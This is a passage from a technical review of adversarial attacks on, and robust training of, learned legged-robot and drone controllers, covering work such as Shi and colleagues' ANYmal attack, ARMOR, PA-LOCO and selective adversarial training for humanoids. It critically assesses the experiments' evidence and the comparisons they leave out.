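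The last term of the objective, a penalty weighted by $\lambda$, makes the attack smoother. Without it, the adversary tends to jump between its most extreme permitted values, which real sensor errors rarely do. The penalty multiplies together a measure of the size of each layer's weights, similar to the quantity in Pedley and colleagues' robustness bound, but here it limits how sharply the adversary can react. It may rule out some more harmful attacks, so the results apply to fairly smooth errors, not to every error within the stated limits.

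### Random pushes and human volunteers

Shi and colleagues first demonstrated the method on the blind policy, a small network with two hidden layers, trained with a public implementation of reinforcement learning. It had no teacher or history encoder. The simulated robot walked forward at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground while the adversary pushed its body.

For comparison, the robot also went through four standard push tests with the same force limit: a constant random push, a new random push every two seconds, a maximum-strength push in a new random direction every two seconds, and a random push lasting 0.2 seconds. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

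The robot did not fall in any of the thousand trials with random pushes. If the trials are independent, we can be 95% confident that such pushes cause a fall less than about 0.3% of the time. But the trials provide almost no evidence about pushes timed to the robot's movements.

Engineers often look for weaknesses by hand, so Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try to topple a simulated robot running the blind policy. The volunteers used joysticks to push the robot with up to 100 newtons along each axis and to change its sideways and turning commands. After learning the controls, each volunteer had five minutes, and three succeeded.

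For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained an adversary without the joint readings, which the volunteers couldn't see as numbers, and let it change its output only five times a second. It made the robot fall after 1.38 seconds on average, or about seven changes of output. The three successful volunteers took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, and their robots fell less violently. The results show that a few minutes of manual testing can easily miss a weakness. Because the adversary had been trained on this controller in advance and the volunteers hadn't, the times can't be used to compare how quickly people and networks find one.

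#### Randomized pushes in training

The blind policy had trained without random pushes, so domain randomization might have protected it. Shi and colleagues trained a similar policy that also received terrain heights as inputs, under random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. A new adversary limited to the same 100 newtons still made the robot fall.

They then lowered the limit until each controller withstood its own adversary. The policy trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, and fine-tuning it against an adversary raised the threshold further, most clearly on uneven ground. A better adversary might need less force, as with any learned attack.

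### Falling within three degrees

The Miki policy was a harder target. It had trained with noise and outside forces, and it rarely failed in the field. In the hardware test, the adversary could use only false orientation readings and commands, because the researchers couldn't apply precisely chosen forces to a real robot's feet.

With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the attack succeeded both in simulation and on the real ANYmal, and the joints moved similarly in both. The experimenters stopped the real robot before it hit the ground. When they scaled the orientation errors down to at most 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both settings. This doesn't show that 2 degrees is a safe limit, because the adversary had learned its sequence for errors of up to 3 degrees, and one trained with a limit of 2 might have found a different sequence that worked.

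To check whether 3 degrees was realistic, Shi and colleagues compared the robot's orientation estimate with measurements from a motion-capture system, which tracks the body with external cameras. The error peaked at almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground, and it tends to be larger on slippery or uneven ground. They conclude that the risk of such a failure during ordinary operation is "non-negligible".

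The measurements support them on the size of the errors but not on their timing. Ordinary estimation errors aren't coordinated with the operator's commands to topple the robot, as the adversary's were. More than 1,700 metres of tunnels, stairs and caves without a fall suggests that harmful coincidences are rare, although a fleet working every day would cover that distance many times over.

In simulation, Shi and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each of the three channels and for every combination of them. No single-channel adversary could make the Miki policy fall, but every adversary that used two or more channels did. This could happen if, for example, a robot can recover only while its centre of mass stays within 10 cm of its normal position. If a sudden sidestep shifts it by 6 cm and a false tilt reading makes the robot lean another 6 cm the same way, the robot falls, though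 it would survive either disturbance alone. Such a robot would pass tests that check sensor errors, commands and pushes one at a time.

The adversary also learned to use the terrain. On simulated stairs, it turned the robot towards the edge before attacking, whereas on flat ground it attacked at once. By changing the weights in the auxiliary reward, the researchers obtained adversaries that caused failures other than falls. These adversaries made the robot's body hit its own front leg or drove a knee motor past its torque limit. Each training run tends to settle on a single strategy, so one successful attack does not reveal all of the controller's weaknesses.

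### Repairing the controller

Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Miki policy. During fine-tuning, there was a 5% chance that an adversary able to use all three channels replaced the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance low because an adversary that easily topples the robot can make it overcautious.

After fine-tuning, they trained new adversaries with orientation limits of 0.1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 degrees, where 5 degrees was the largest error they considered realistic. All of these adversaries failed, both in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator also pushed the robot. Before fine-tuning, the robot had fallen under an adversary limited to 3 degrees.

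They found little cost in normal performance. The table gives the change after fine-tuning on each type of ground.

| Terrain | Change in average joint torque (newton-metres) | Change in average tracking error (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.42 | +0.002 |
| Rough | −1.76 | −0.006 |
| Standard stairs | +0.26 | +0.008 |
| Random stones | −0.26 | +0.006 |

The robot followed its commands slightly less accurately on three of the four terrains, but the largest increase in tracking error was under 2% of the top speed the adversary could request. Adversarial training reduced total reward by 45% on HalfCheetah, a much larger loss, but the two results aren't directly comparable because here the adversary appeared in only a small share of training and the measure was tracking error. Shi and colleagues report the changes without the original torques or the spread between training runs,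 so it is hard to say how much the 1.76 newton-metre change in torque matters.

The fine-tuned robot also stayed upright on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance. It walked over sand, slippery ditches and mountain roads as well. These are demonstrations without success rates.

The failed re-attacks are better evidence of robustness than the demonstrations, because they were adaptive. Still, the researchers' experiments with the blind policy give a reason for caution. In one, the first adversary could push the robot to only one side. Fine-tuning against those pushes protected the robot from them, but a second adversary, which could push either way, toppled it from the other side.

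In another experiment, they deliberately left sideways pushes out of the original training. The first adversary attacked from the left, and after the controller was fine-tuned against it, a second attacked from the right. The robot resisted pushes from both sides much better only after fine-tuning against both adversaries. The Miki policy's adversaries were not restricted in direction, but they would not have exposed a weakness outside their three channels, such as vulnerability to a false terrain map.

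The adversary's contribution to the improvement is also uncertain. The fine-tuned controller had more training than the original, and Shi and colleagues don't report a controller given the same extra training with random disturbances alone. They also don't explain how the fine-tuning handled the privileged teacher. They describe restarting the actor and critic from saved weights, which could mean fine-tuning the teacher and training a new student, or training the student directly on reward.

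In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2025) use an adversary during training instead of adding one afterwards. A second network sets the forces on the robot based on its current state, because forces drawn from a fixed distribution include too few difficult cases that the robot could still learn to survive.

### The missing comparison

The attack does not show whether privileged information made the Miki policy easier to topple, because Shi and colleagues did not attack a matched controller trained without it. The blind policy, which had no privileged teacher, also fell. But it had no memory or map either, and its adversary pushed the body with up to 100 newtons, so comparing the two policies would not isolate the effect of privileged information.

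One extra experiment tested an attack on a model predictive controller, which uses a physics model to plan the next few moments of movement and replans continually. It contains no learned latent and needs no teacher. A learned adversary toppled it in simulation using false orientation readings and harmful commands, under the same limits as for the Miki policy. So a controller can be vulnerable to this kind of attack without privileged training or a neural network. The experiment used the A1, a much lighter robot than ANYmal, so it can't show which type of controller is more fragile.

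A false tilt reading could topple the Miki policy in at least two ways. The policy might react to it directly, by leaning to correct a tilt that isn't there. Or the reading might corrupt the latent, where the GRU could retain the error for many steps and so misestimate the contact forces or the reliability of the map. Only the second would involve what the student learned from privileged information.

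Researchers could separate these explanations in simulation by running a second copy of the belief encoder on the true readings. They would give the policy that copy's latent while its other inputs still contained the false tilt. If the robot stayed up, the corrupted latent was necessary for the fall. They could also use Miki and colleagues' decoder to see how the estimated terrain changed during an attack. Shi and colleagues report neither test.

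The missing control would need to walk as well as the attacked policy. On rough ground, a controller trained without a privileged teacher may walk so badly that it is easy to topple for that reason alone, as the failure of Lee and colleagues' directly trained network suggests. But the hardware attack took place on flat ground, where even the blind policy walks competently. A useful comparison would be a recurrent policy with the same inputs and randomization, trained without a teacher or a privileged critic until it walked equally well on flat ground.

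### Attacks since 2024

No independent team appears to have repeated the attack on the Miki policy. The closest later experiment, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), trained a new adversary against a simulated ANYmal and compared it with random noise and a single-step gradient attack. The experiment is not a replication because the robot's controller learned by ordinary reinforcement learning.

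The adversary in the 2024 attack received the phase of the robot's gait among its observations, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether its attacks depended on that input. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) therefore goes beyond the evidence when it cites the attack as proof that an attacker can exploit weak moments in the gait.

Other researchers now use learned adversaries to test safety systems. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) simulates a four-legged Go2 robot and counts a run as a failure if any corner of the robot's torso comes within 10 cm of the ground. Under a learned disturbance, a safety filter that switched to a fallback policy at the last moment kept the robot safe in 38% of trials. A filter that corrected the robot's actions more gradually kept it safe in all 50 trials. Both filters were tested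 against the same adversary, which had trained against a range of controllers. An adversary trained specifically against the better filter might cause more failures.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) gives the clearest example of an attack on a latent, though not in a walking robot. It attacks a planner that compresses camera images into latents and chooses actions to bring the current latent closer to that of a goal image. Changes to the goal image too small for people to notice moved its latent toward a false target, closing 82% to 97% of the squared distance. Corrupting the latent was "necessary but not sufficient" for a catastrophic failure, because planning failed less badly on tasks that depended less on the falsified quantity. By the same reasoning, an adversary could badly distort a walking robot's friction estimate without making it fall on ground where friction hardly affects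 the next step.

The same work also tested whether the planner's predictions could reveal an attack, since a falsified image should differ from them. This check almost always caught a single false camera frame, but it missed the attack about half the time when the false frames were consistent with one another over time. A similar check on ANYmal's orientation would face the harder kind of error, because Shi and colleagues trained their adversary to change its errors smoothly.

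## A drone controller trained with knowledge of sensor attacks

The Miki policy's teacher received privileged information about the robot's surroundings, such as terrain, friction and contact forces, but Shi and colleagues toppled the robot by falsifying its estimate of its own tilt. In simulation, engineers add false readings themselves, so they know the size of every error and can give it to a teacher. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *ARMOR* to train a controller for a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. The student has to infer the attack rather than the friction or the shape of the ground.

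Dash and colleagues presented the work at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2026 and released the code.

### A teacher that knows the bias

At each step, the controller receives the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation speed along three axes as 12 numbers, $o_t$. An attack adds a bias to some of these numbers. The privileged information, $x_t$, describes which sensor gives false readings, which numbers it affects, how large the bias is and how long the attack lasts. One example in the paper is a GPS bias of −5 m along the x axis.

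Suppose the GPS reading is 7 m and the bias is −5 m. The reading is the true position plus the bias, so the drone is at $7 - (-5) = 12$ m. If its goal is at 12 m, it should hover. A controller that took the reading as the true position would fly another 5 m and stop at 17 m, where the GPS reads 12 m.

The teacher encoder compresses $o_t$ and $x_t$ into a latent, $\bar l_t$, which is the policy's only input. The encoder is a variational auto-encoder, like DreamWaQ's, and its loss is

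$$L_{\text{teacher}} = L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{aux}}.$$

- $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the error in reconstructing $o_t$ and $x_t$ from the latent.
- $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty for distance from a standard normal.
- $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the error in predicting the type of attack.

None of these terms requires the latent to contain the true position. A latent that stored 7 and −5 separately would have a low loss, and the policy would then have to learn the subtraction through its reward. The policy trains alongside the encoder by reinforcement learning. Its reward rises as the drone nears the goal, with penalties for tilting, moving and abrupt changes in commands.

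Knowing the bias should make this learning problem much easier. A reading of 7 m sometimes corresponds to a true value of 7 m and sometimes to 12 m, so without $x_t$ the same action can lead to very different rewards when nothing in the policy's input explains the difference. Adding $x_t$ to the input lets the policy distinguish the two cases from the start of training.

The student encoder then learns to produce the same latent without $x_t$. It is a recurrent network that receives a history $H_t$ of past readings, and it minimises

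$$L_{\text{student}} = \lVert l_t(H_t) - \bar l_t(o_t, x_t)\rVert^2 + \lVert a_t(l_t) - a_t(\bar l_t)\rVert^2 + L_{\text{attack}}.$$

Here $l_t$ is the student's latent, $a_t(\cdot)$ is the policy's action for a given latent, and $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the student's error in predicting the type of attack. The policy stays fixed, as in Rapid Motor Adaptation. The action term gives extra weight to errors in the latent that would change how the drone flies.

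ANYmal's policy received its sensor readings both directly and through the latent. Dash and colleagues removed the direct path because they expected that path to weaken the latent's protection. The student still computes its latent from the falsified readings, so the error can reach the policy through the latent. Removing the direct path only ensures that every reading passes through a network trained to correct it. The experiments don't include a version with both paths, so the benefit of removing the direct one is unknown.

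### What a history of readings can reveal

The student has to find the −5 m without a label. Suppose the drone is flying at 1 m per second and passes the 12 m mark just as the attack begins. The simulator advances in steps of 0.004 seconds, so the position readings might be

$$11.992,\quad 11.996,\quad 7.000,\quad 7.004.$$

The velocity reading stays at 1 m per second throughout. No drone can move back 5 m in 0.004 seconds, so the jump shows that there is a bias and how large it is.

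This evidence may not last through an attack. If the history contains 200 entries, one per simulation step, it covers only 0.8 seconds, while the simulated GPS attacks lasted up to a minute. Once the jump has left the window, the readings increase smoothly from 7.000 to 7.796 m, exactly as they would with a correctly working GPS on a drone flying that path. No network can then distinguish the two cases unless the encoder carries memory over from earlier windows or some other reading is affected.

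This is another example of the imitation gap. If both cases are equally likely, a student trained on squared error learns a latent halfway between the teacher's two latents. Suppose this makes the policy act as if the drone were at 9.5 m. The drone will keep flying until its estimated position reaches the goal at 12 m, which happens when the sensor reads 9.5 m. If the drone isn't under attack, it stops at 9.5 m, 2.5 m short of the goal. If it is, it stops at 14.5 m, 2.5 m past the goal.

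A bias that grows slowly is even harder to measure. If it grows by 0.1 m per second, it reaches 5 m after 50 seconds but changes by only 0.08 m within any one window. The student can infer the growth rate if the position readings advance at 0.9 m per second while the velocity reading is 1 m per second, but calculating the total bias also requires the attack's start time.

Dash and colleagues' results don't show this difficulty. Their GPS attacks were drifts of 1 to 20 m, and the student succeeded in 87% of missions under them, about the same as its average over all five sensors they attacked. The encoder may have retained information from earlier windows, or the definition of success may have been loose enough to hide the errors.

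### Success under known attacks

The main tests falsified one of five sensors at a time. They compared ARMOR with RARL, which trains a policy and an adversary in alternation, and with a Hybrid Recovery Policy, which hands control from a neural network to a conventional stabilising controller when the drone leaves a safe region. (Pinto and colleagues' original RARL adversary pushed the robot, but here the adversary falsifies its readings.)

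| Falsified sensor | Bias added in simulation | Hybrid Recovery Policy | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Drifting, 1 to 20 m | 40% | 82% | 87% |
| Gyroscope | Oscillating, 1 to 90 degrees | 32% | 78% | 83% |
| Accelerometer | Oscillating, 0.5 to 1 m per second | 30% | 80% | 83% |
| Magnetometer (compass heading) | Random, 10 to 90 degrees | 62% | 92% | 94% |
| Optical flow (horizontal movement) | Random, 0.1 to 0.5 m | 46% | 83% | 90% |
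| Mean | | 42% | 83% | 87.4% |

Neither ARMOR nor RARL crashed in these tests. The Hybrid Recovery Policy crashed in 15% to 60% of missions, perhaps because false readings can also cause errors in its fallback controller. An ordinary policy with no encoder crashed every time the GPS or gyroscope readings were false.

ARMOR's advantage over RARL averages only 4.4 points, and Dash and colleagues don't state how many missions each percentage represents. If each represents 100 missions, the 5-point difference for GPS is about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for ARMOR doing better on all five sensors, but a single lucky training run could also produce that pattern.

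The success criterion is lenient: a mission succeeds if the drone ends within 5 m of its goal, although in training the goal is a sphere with a radius of 0.1 m. A drone that relied entirely on a GPS reading with a 4 m bias could miss by 4 m and still succeed. So could the student in the example above, which misses by 2.5 m with or without an attack. The tolerance can't explain all of ARMOR's success, because the ordinary policy was judged by the same tolerance and still crashed. But success rates with a 1 m tolerance would show more clearly whether the student had recovered the bias.

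The other accuracy measure, average distance from the ideal position, is hard to reconcile with the success rate. ARMOR's average during GPS attacks was 0.1 m, yet 13% of its missions failed. If the drones in those missions had been 5 m off course throughout the attack, they alone would have raised the average to at least $0.13 \times 5 = 0.65$ m. Dash and colleagues don't explain these failures. Perhaps the drones went off course after the attack or ran out of time.

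### Attacks missing from training

ARMOR had a much larger advantage when the test attacks differed from those in training. Dash and colleagues trained controllers with false readings from only one sensor, then tested them with false readings from other sensors. Each entry gives the success rate, followed by the crash rate.

| False sensor in training | False sensors in testing | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
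| GPS | Gyroscope | 0% / 60% | 60% / 0% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% / 75% | 50% / 10% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% / 70% | 70% / 5% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5% / 80% | 55% / 8% |

These differences are too large to dismiss as random variation between missions. They suggest that ARMOR learned something more general than a correction for one sensor. They also show a weakness of narrow adversarial training, though an engineer worried about several sensors would normally train against attacks on all of them.

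Memory may have contributed more to this result than the privileged labels. A network trained to notice when position readings disagree with velocity readings might also learn how orientation and rotation speed normally relate. The labels are not an obvious explanation because, when training contained only GPS attacks, no label described a false gyroscope reading, so neither the teacher nor the student had an example of how to correct one.

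The variational encoder could also have helped. It outputs a variance as well as a mean, and Dash and colleagues argue that this measure of uncertainty lets the policy adjust its behaviour under unfamiliar attacks. Testing this would require a version of the controller without the variance or with an ordinary encoder. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation is limited when several sensors give false readings at once.

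### Whether the robustness was free

Dash and colleagues report no loss of performance when there are no attacks. The teacher, the student and the ordinary policy all reached an episode reward of about 2,200 after 500,000 training steps, averaged over five training runs, so the latent evidently didn't make flying harder to learn.

But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the learning curves with and without attacks appear to come from separate training runs. If so, the reward of 2,200 was earned by controllers trained without attacks. The attack-trained controller could earn less when its sensors aren't under attack, because the student may infer a bias that isn't there. For example, if a gust moved the drone sideways and the encoder mistook this movement for a false reading, the policy would "correct" an accurate position. Mehta and colleagues' load-carrying robot had a similar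 problem and strayed more from a straight path when nobody was pushing it.

RARL's reward without attacks is also missing from the paper, so we can't tell whether ARMOR preserves normal performance better than adversarial training. The loss of normal performance from adversarial training varied widely among the simulated robots discussed earlier, so it could be small or large on this drone.

Dash and colleagues also don't give a combined training time for ARMOR's teacher and student. Under attack, the teacher reached a reward of 2,100 in fewer than 600,000 steps, while RARL took almost 1.2 million. The student converged about as fast as the teacher, but it can start only after the teacher has finished. If its steps are added to the teacher's, the total is close to RARL's.

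#### What the comparisons isolate

Unlike the ordinary policy, ARMOR has a history, a variational encoder and a teacher with access to the bias, and any of these could have prevented the crashes. Memory alone is a plausible explanation, since it helped Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained policies, which had no labels for the false readings.

ARMOR was not compared with a recurrent policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same falsified readings, without the labels in $x_t$. If that policy matched ARMOR, the benefit would come from memory and exposure to attacks, whereas if it did worse or needed many more training steps, the benefit would come from the labels. Another useful comparison would be to train a network to estimate the bias and subtract it from the reading. Kumar and colleagues found that estimating physical parameters worked worse than using a latent on their walking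 robot, but a sensor bias is a simpler quantity with a known correction.

The tests use preset attacks, such as a drifting or oscillating bias, and no attacker adapts to the encoder, so none of them measures worst-case performance. An attacker trained against the finished student could do far more harm, as a learned adversary did to one of Nakanishi and colleagues' Hopper controllers. The tests also don't show whether the student would do better in the worst case than the RARL policy, which was trained against an adversary.

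Dash and colleagues ran all the flights in one simulator, not on a physical drone. On many real drones, a filter combines the sensor readings into an estimate before the controller receives it. A false position reading can then alter the velocity estimate too, which would remove some of the disagreement between position and velocity that a student could use to detect the attack.

*ASGARD* (2026) applies the same design to false commands. The teacher's privileged information describes an attack on the drone's action commands instead of its sensors. The policy sends its command, and a second network, the monitor, compares the command that arrives with the latent and the expected next state, then sends a corrected command to the motors. The student versions of the encoder and the monitor use the history of the drone's movement. The correction can help only if the attack happens before the command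 reaches the monitor, since a command altered afterward would still reach the motors.

### Knowing that a motor has failed

A failed motor is easier to detect than a constant GPS bias because the robot tests the motor many times a second by sending it commands. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini et al., 2026) uses this on Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. In each simulated run, one of its 12 joints weakens at a random moment. The weakened joint keeps a quarter of its torque early in training, and this fraction falls in small steps to zero as the robot learns to cope.

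They train in a single stage with a privileged critic. The critic's encoder receives 61 privileged numbers, including a list of 12 that marks each joint as working (1) or failed (0), and produces a latent $r_t$. The actor's encoder estimates this latent, as $\hat r_t$, from its last three sets of readings. An alignment term is added to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r_t - r_t)^2\big].$$

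Gravina and colleagues ran more informative ablations than ARMOR's. In one, they removed the alignment term by setting $\lambda$ to zero and kept the privileged critic, the history and the rest of the training unchanged. In the other, they kept the alignment term but reduced the history to the current reading. Each change lowered the average reward over five training runs. The full method came closest to an "oracle" whose actor received the privileged information directly.

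This is good evidence that aligning the latents improves performance after a random fault. However, some or all of the improvement could come from better estimates of the other 49 privileged numbers, which describe quantities such as body velocity, joint speeds, motor torques and foot contacts. Removing only the 12 fault markers would show how much of the improvement depends on knowledge of the fault.

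Adding one past reading to the current one improved performance the most, and further readings added little. Consecutive readings are only 0.02 seconds apart, but they include the difference between each joint's commanded and actual angle, which a working motor starts to reduce at once. If a joint is 0.3 radians from its target in two consecutive readings, the motor may be dead. A constant GPS bias, by contrast, can be undetectable even in a much longer history.

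To compare the trained controllers, Gravina and colleagues cut the power to a random joint on each of 1,024 simulated robots and measured how long they stayed up and how well they followed commands. Knee failures were generally the hardest. After a knee failure the robot often walked on three legs, whereas after a hip failure it could still use the damaged leg for balance. In a second simulator with more realistic communication delays, the robot climbed stairs after a hip motor failed.

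The physical Kyon kept walking on flat ground after losing power in a rear knee. It had no system for mapping the terrain, so the researchers set its terrain inputs to zero. They don't report a success rate for the hardware, and no one searched for the most harmful moment to cut the power. Losing a knee motor while the leg is in the air is probably much less dangerous than losing it while the leg is supporting the body halfway up a step.

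### Knowing that someone has pushed the robot

The third disturbance is a blow to the robot's body. *PA-LOCO* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives its teacher the external forces on a four-legged Go1 robot over the last ten time steps, along with the terrain and other physical quantities. The student learns to match the teacher's actions and latents from one second of sensor readings, with the same two-part loss as ANYmal's student.

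Two features distinguish the method. First, the teacher has a separate encoder for each kind of privileged information, so the forces have their own part of the latent. Second, after the student is trained, a small additional network called the residual policy learns by reinforcement learning to adjust the student's actions.

Xiao and colleagues tested four controllers on the physical robot by swinging a 2.2 or 4.6 kg water bottle into its side as it walked at 1 m per second.

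| Controller | Stayed up, 2.2 kg | Stayed up, 4.6 kg | Sideways shift, 4.6 kg | Recovery time, 4.6 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 1.46 m | 1.98 s |
| Force information, one encoder | 0 | 0 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Force information, separate encoders | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.64 m | 0.89 s |
| The same, with the residual policy (PA-LOCO) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.59 m | 0.75 s |

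The controller with force information and separate encoders moved less than half as far as the domain-randomized one when the heavier bottle hit it. It also lowered its body after the blow, which the domain-randomized controller didn't do. These results are useful because they come from hardware and a repeatable disturbance. But the domain-randomized controller lacks the whole force-adaptation mechanism, and it isn't clear how much other privileged information it trained with, so the comparison tests the overall training design rather than the force labels alone. The residual policy's contribution is less certain because it prevented only one additional fall in ten trials.

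The single-encoder controller trained with the same kind of force information and showed no instability in simulation, but on the real robot it was too unstable to test. Xiao and colleagues think that a single encoder mixes the effects of outside forces with those of other changes, such as a new speed command. When the command rises suddenly from 0 to 1 m per second, the body accelerates much as it would after a push from behind. If the encoder confuses the two, the policy may make the robot brace against a push that never happened.

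Privileged knowledge of a disturbance can therefore lower normal performance, depending on how the encoder represents the disturbance. ARMOR also combines the attack and the drone's state in one latent. Its simulated results show no comparable instability, but the single-encoder controller's simulated results showed none either.

The bottle always struck the robot's right side, and no adversary chose when or where it hit. A test closer to Shi and colleagues' attack would train an adversary to push the robot under each controller, with the same limit on force. This could show whether an adversary can exploit the student's estimate of the force, for instance by pushing one way until the robot braces and then reversing.

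### When the privileged data are wrong

ARMOR's simulator labels every bias exactly. To add training data from real flights, engineers would have to estimate the bias with other instruments, and some labels would be wrong.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, tested errors of this kind in training robot arms. They took a policy that could already perform a task and trained it further to avoid unsafe movements, such as poking an object with the gripper. They used privileged data, such as object positions, to calculate a safety cost during this training, but the finished policy runs without those data.

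Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the privileged data during this extra training. The method still worked well until the typical noise reached 12% of the data's magnitude, or errors of about ±2 cm. This matters because they got the positions from a vision system in their experiments with real arms, and that system makes mistakes. They added noise only to the training data, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone falsified the robot's own readings during use.

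The noise also averaged zero, which makes it fairly easy to tolerate. Suppose a drone's true GPS bias is −5 m, and half the labels are −4 m and half are −6 m. A student trained on squared error to predict the bias learns the average, −5 m, and correctly places the drone at 12 m when the GPS reads 7 m. If every label is −4 m, the student learns −4 m and places the drone at 11 m, and more data with the same error won't help. Wu and colleagues didn't test a constant error or one chosen by an adversary.

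## Training humanoid robots against an adversary that sees the full state

ARMOR's teacher received privileged information about attacks so that its student could learn to correct for them. An attacker can receive privileged information too. *Keep on Going* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a 29-joint humanoid robot, against an adversary that received the simulator's privileged information as well as everything the controller observed. The adversary is not needed when the robot runs, so it can use values that no real sensor measures. Shi and colleagues gave their ANYmal adversary only the walking policy's observations.

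The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and at the AAAI conference in 2026 with revised results. It covers two tasks. In perceptive walking, the robot follows speed commands over rough ground, using a laser-built map of 121 heights in a one-metre square around it. In whole-body tracking, the robot copies recorded human movements, including dances.

The walking controller's own training also uses privileged information. Its critic receives the body's true velocity and other simulator values, and its policy acts on privileged quantities estimated from past readings. Zhang, Cao and colleagues didn't vary this part of the training, so their results can't show how it affects robustness.

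### What the adversary can change

The adversary can add errors to the readings from the robot's body, scale or shift the heights in the map, and alter the policy's actions, which are target positions for the joints. It can also weaken or strengthen the motors. Each motor's torque depends on two gains, $K_P$ and $K_D$:

$$\tau = K_P(q^* - q) - K_D\,\dot q.$$

Here $q^*$ is the joint's target angle, $q$ is its actual angle and $\dot q$ is its speed. If $K_P$ is 100 and a motionless joint is 0.1 radians short of its target, the torque is 10 newton-metres. If the adversary lowers $K_P$ by a fifth, the torque falls to 8 newton-metres, so the leg pushes less than the policy requires even though every sensor reading is accurate.

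This attack is broader than the one on ANYmal, which did not change the joint readings or the terrain map. In whole-body tracking the robot has no map, so the adversary can change everything except the terrain heights. The main text gives no numerical limits for these changes, so it is hard to judge how realistic the attacks are.

### Charging the adversary for each attack

A persistent attack changes something at every time step. A selective attack also chooses when to act. At each step, the adversary outputs a perturbation and a switch $b_t$, which is 1 to apply the perturbation and 0 to leave the robot alone. Zhang, Cao and colleagues start from a fixed budget of attacks per run, then replace it with a penalty $\lambda$ for each one:

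$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat R_t\Big] - \lambda \sum_t b_t.$$

The attack reward $\hat R_t$ is similar to the one used against ANYmal. It rises when the robot falls, tilts, rocks or moves quickly up and down.

Suppose the adversary gains 10 points when the robot falls and loses $\lambda = 0.1$ points for each step it attacks. On flat ground, ten steps of attack raise the chance of a fall by one percentage point. The adversary gains 0.1 points on average and loses 1, so it does better by waiting. At the foot of a staircase, the same ten steps raise the chance by 60 percentage points, so it gains 6 points on average and still loses 1. Attacking would increase its average score in both places if $\lambda$ were 0.001, and in neither if $\lambda$ were 10.

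The trained adversary behaved much like this. In one simulated run, it left the robot alone on flat ground, then attacked for a few steps as the robot was about to climb stairs, and made it fall. It attacked more often on difficult terrain than on flat ground, and more often during dances than during simple walking.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues give two reasons to expect that persistent attacks will make a policy over-cautious. The attacks come at stable moments as well as vulnerable ones, so much of the training goes into attacks that would never topple the robot. Constant attacks also change the situations the robot trains in so much that they no longer resemble normal walking.

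For example, a normal stride on flat ground might earn 1 point per step without an attack and 0.5 with one, while a cautious shuffle earns 0.7 either way. A policy trained under constant attack learns to shuffle, which earns 0.3 points per step less than striding once the attacks stop. If the attacks affect only a tenth of the steps, striding averages 0.95, so training favors it over shuffling.

### The training loop

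The controller starts from a policy that can already do the task, and the adversary starts from random weights. They then take turns training, as in RARL, and the adversary goes first in each round.

In RARL, the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. Zhang, Cao and colleagues argue that an adversary with that reward may stop improving, which leaves the controller training against weak attacks. Their adversary instead maximises its own expected return minus the robot's. An attack therefore scores well if it makes a fall more likely, and even better if it also disrupts the task. Separate critics estimate the two returns.

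### Success against random and chosen disturbances

The baselines were a controller trained without disturbances, one trained with domain randomization, and one trained against persistent attacks. Random disturbances and adversarial attacks had the same limits and affected the same quantities. The success rates in simulation, reported for the two tasks together, show how often the robot stayed up:

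| Test condition | Trained without disturbances | Trained with domain randomization | Trained against selective attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Selective attacks | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

The randomized controller's drop from 94.4% to 0% is good evidence that how the disturbances are chosen matters, because their permitted size didn't change. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast between random and learned pushes.

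The 95.7% can't count as worst-case performance, because Zhang, Cao and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new adversary against the finished controller. In their training loop, the controller always trains last, so it would already have learned to resist an adversary taken from that loop. A new adversary might find another weakness, as Shi and colleagues' second adversary did when it toppled a repaired controller from the other side.

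#### Performance without disturbances

The paper doesn't give success rates without disturbances, but it reports how closely the walking robots followed their commands. Without disturbances, the average speed error was 0.19 metres per second after selective adversarial training and 0.25 after domain randomization. With random disturbances, the errors were 0.21 and 0.28, so the adversarially trained controller was more accurate under random disturbances than the other was without them. In whole-body tracking, selective adversarial training also gave smaller errors than domain randomization on every measure, with and without disturbances.

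So adversarial training appears to have improved normal performance here, unlike in Nakanishi and colleagues' experiments on HalfCheetah. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because in an earlier version of the paper the undisturbed speed errors were 0.195 and 0.206, a difference of about 5% instead of 24%.

Domain randomization can make a robot slower and less precise, so the natural baseline for normal performance is the controller trained without disturbances. The paper doesn't report that controller's tracking errors. The adversarially trained controller started from a finished policy, so it may also have had more training than the randomized one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues don't say whether they gave the randomized controller the same extra training.

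### Fewer attacks or better-timed ones

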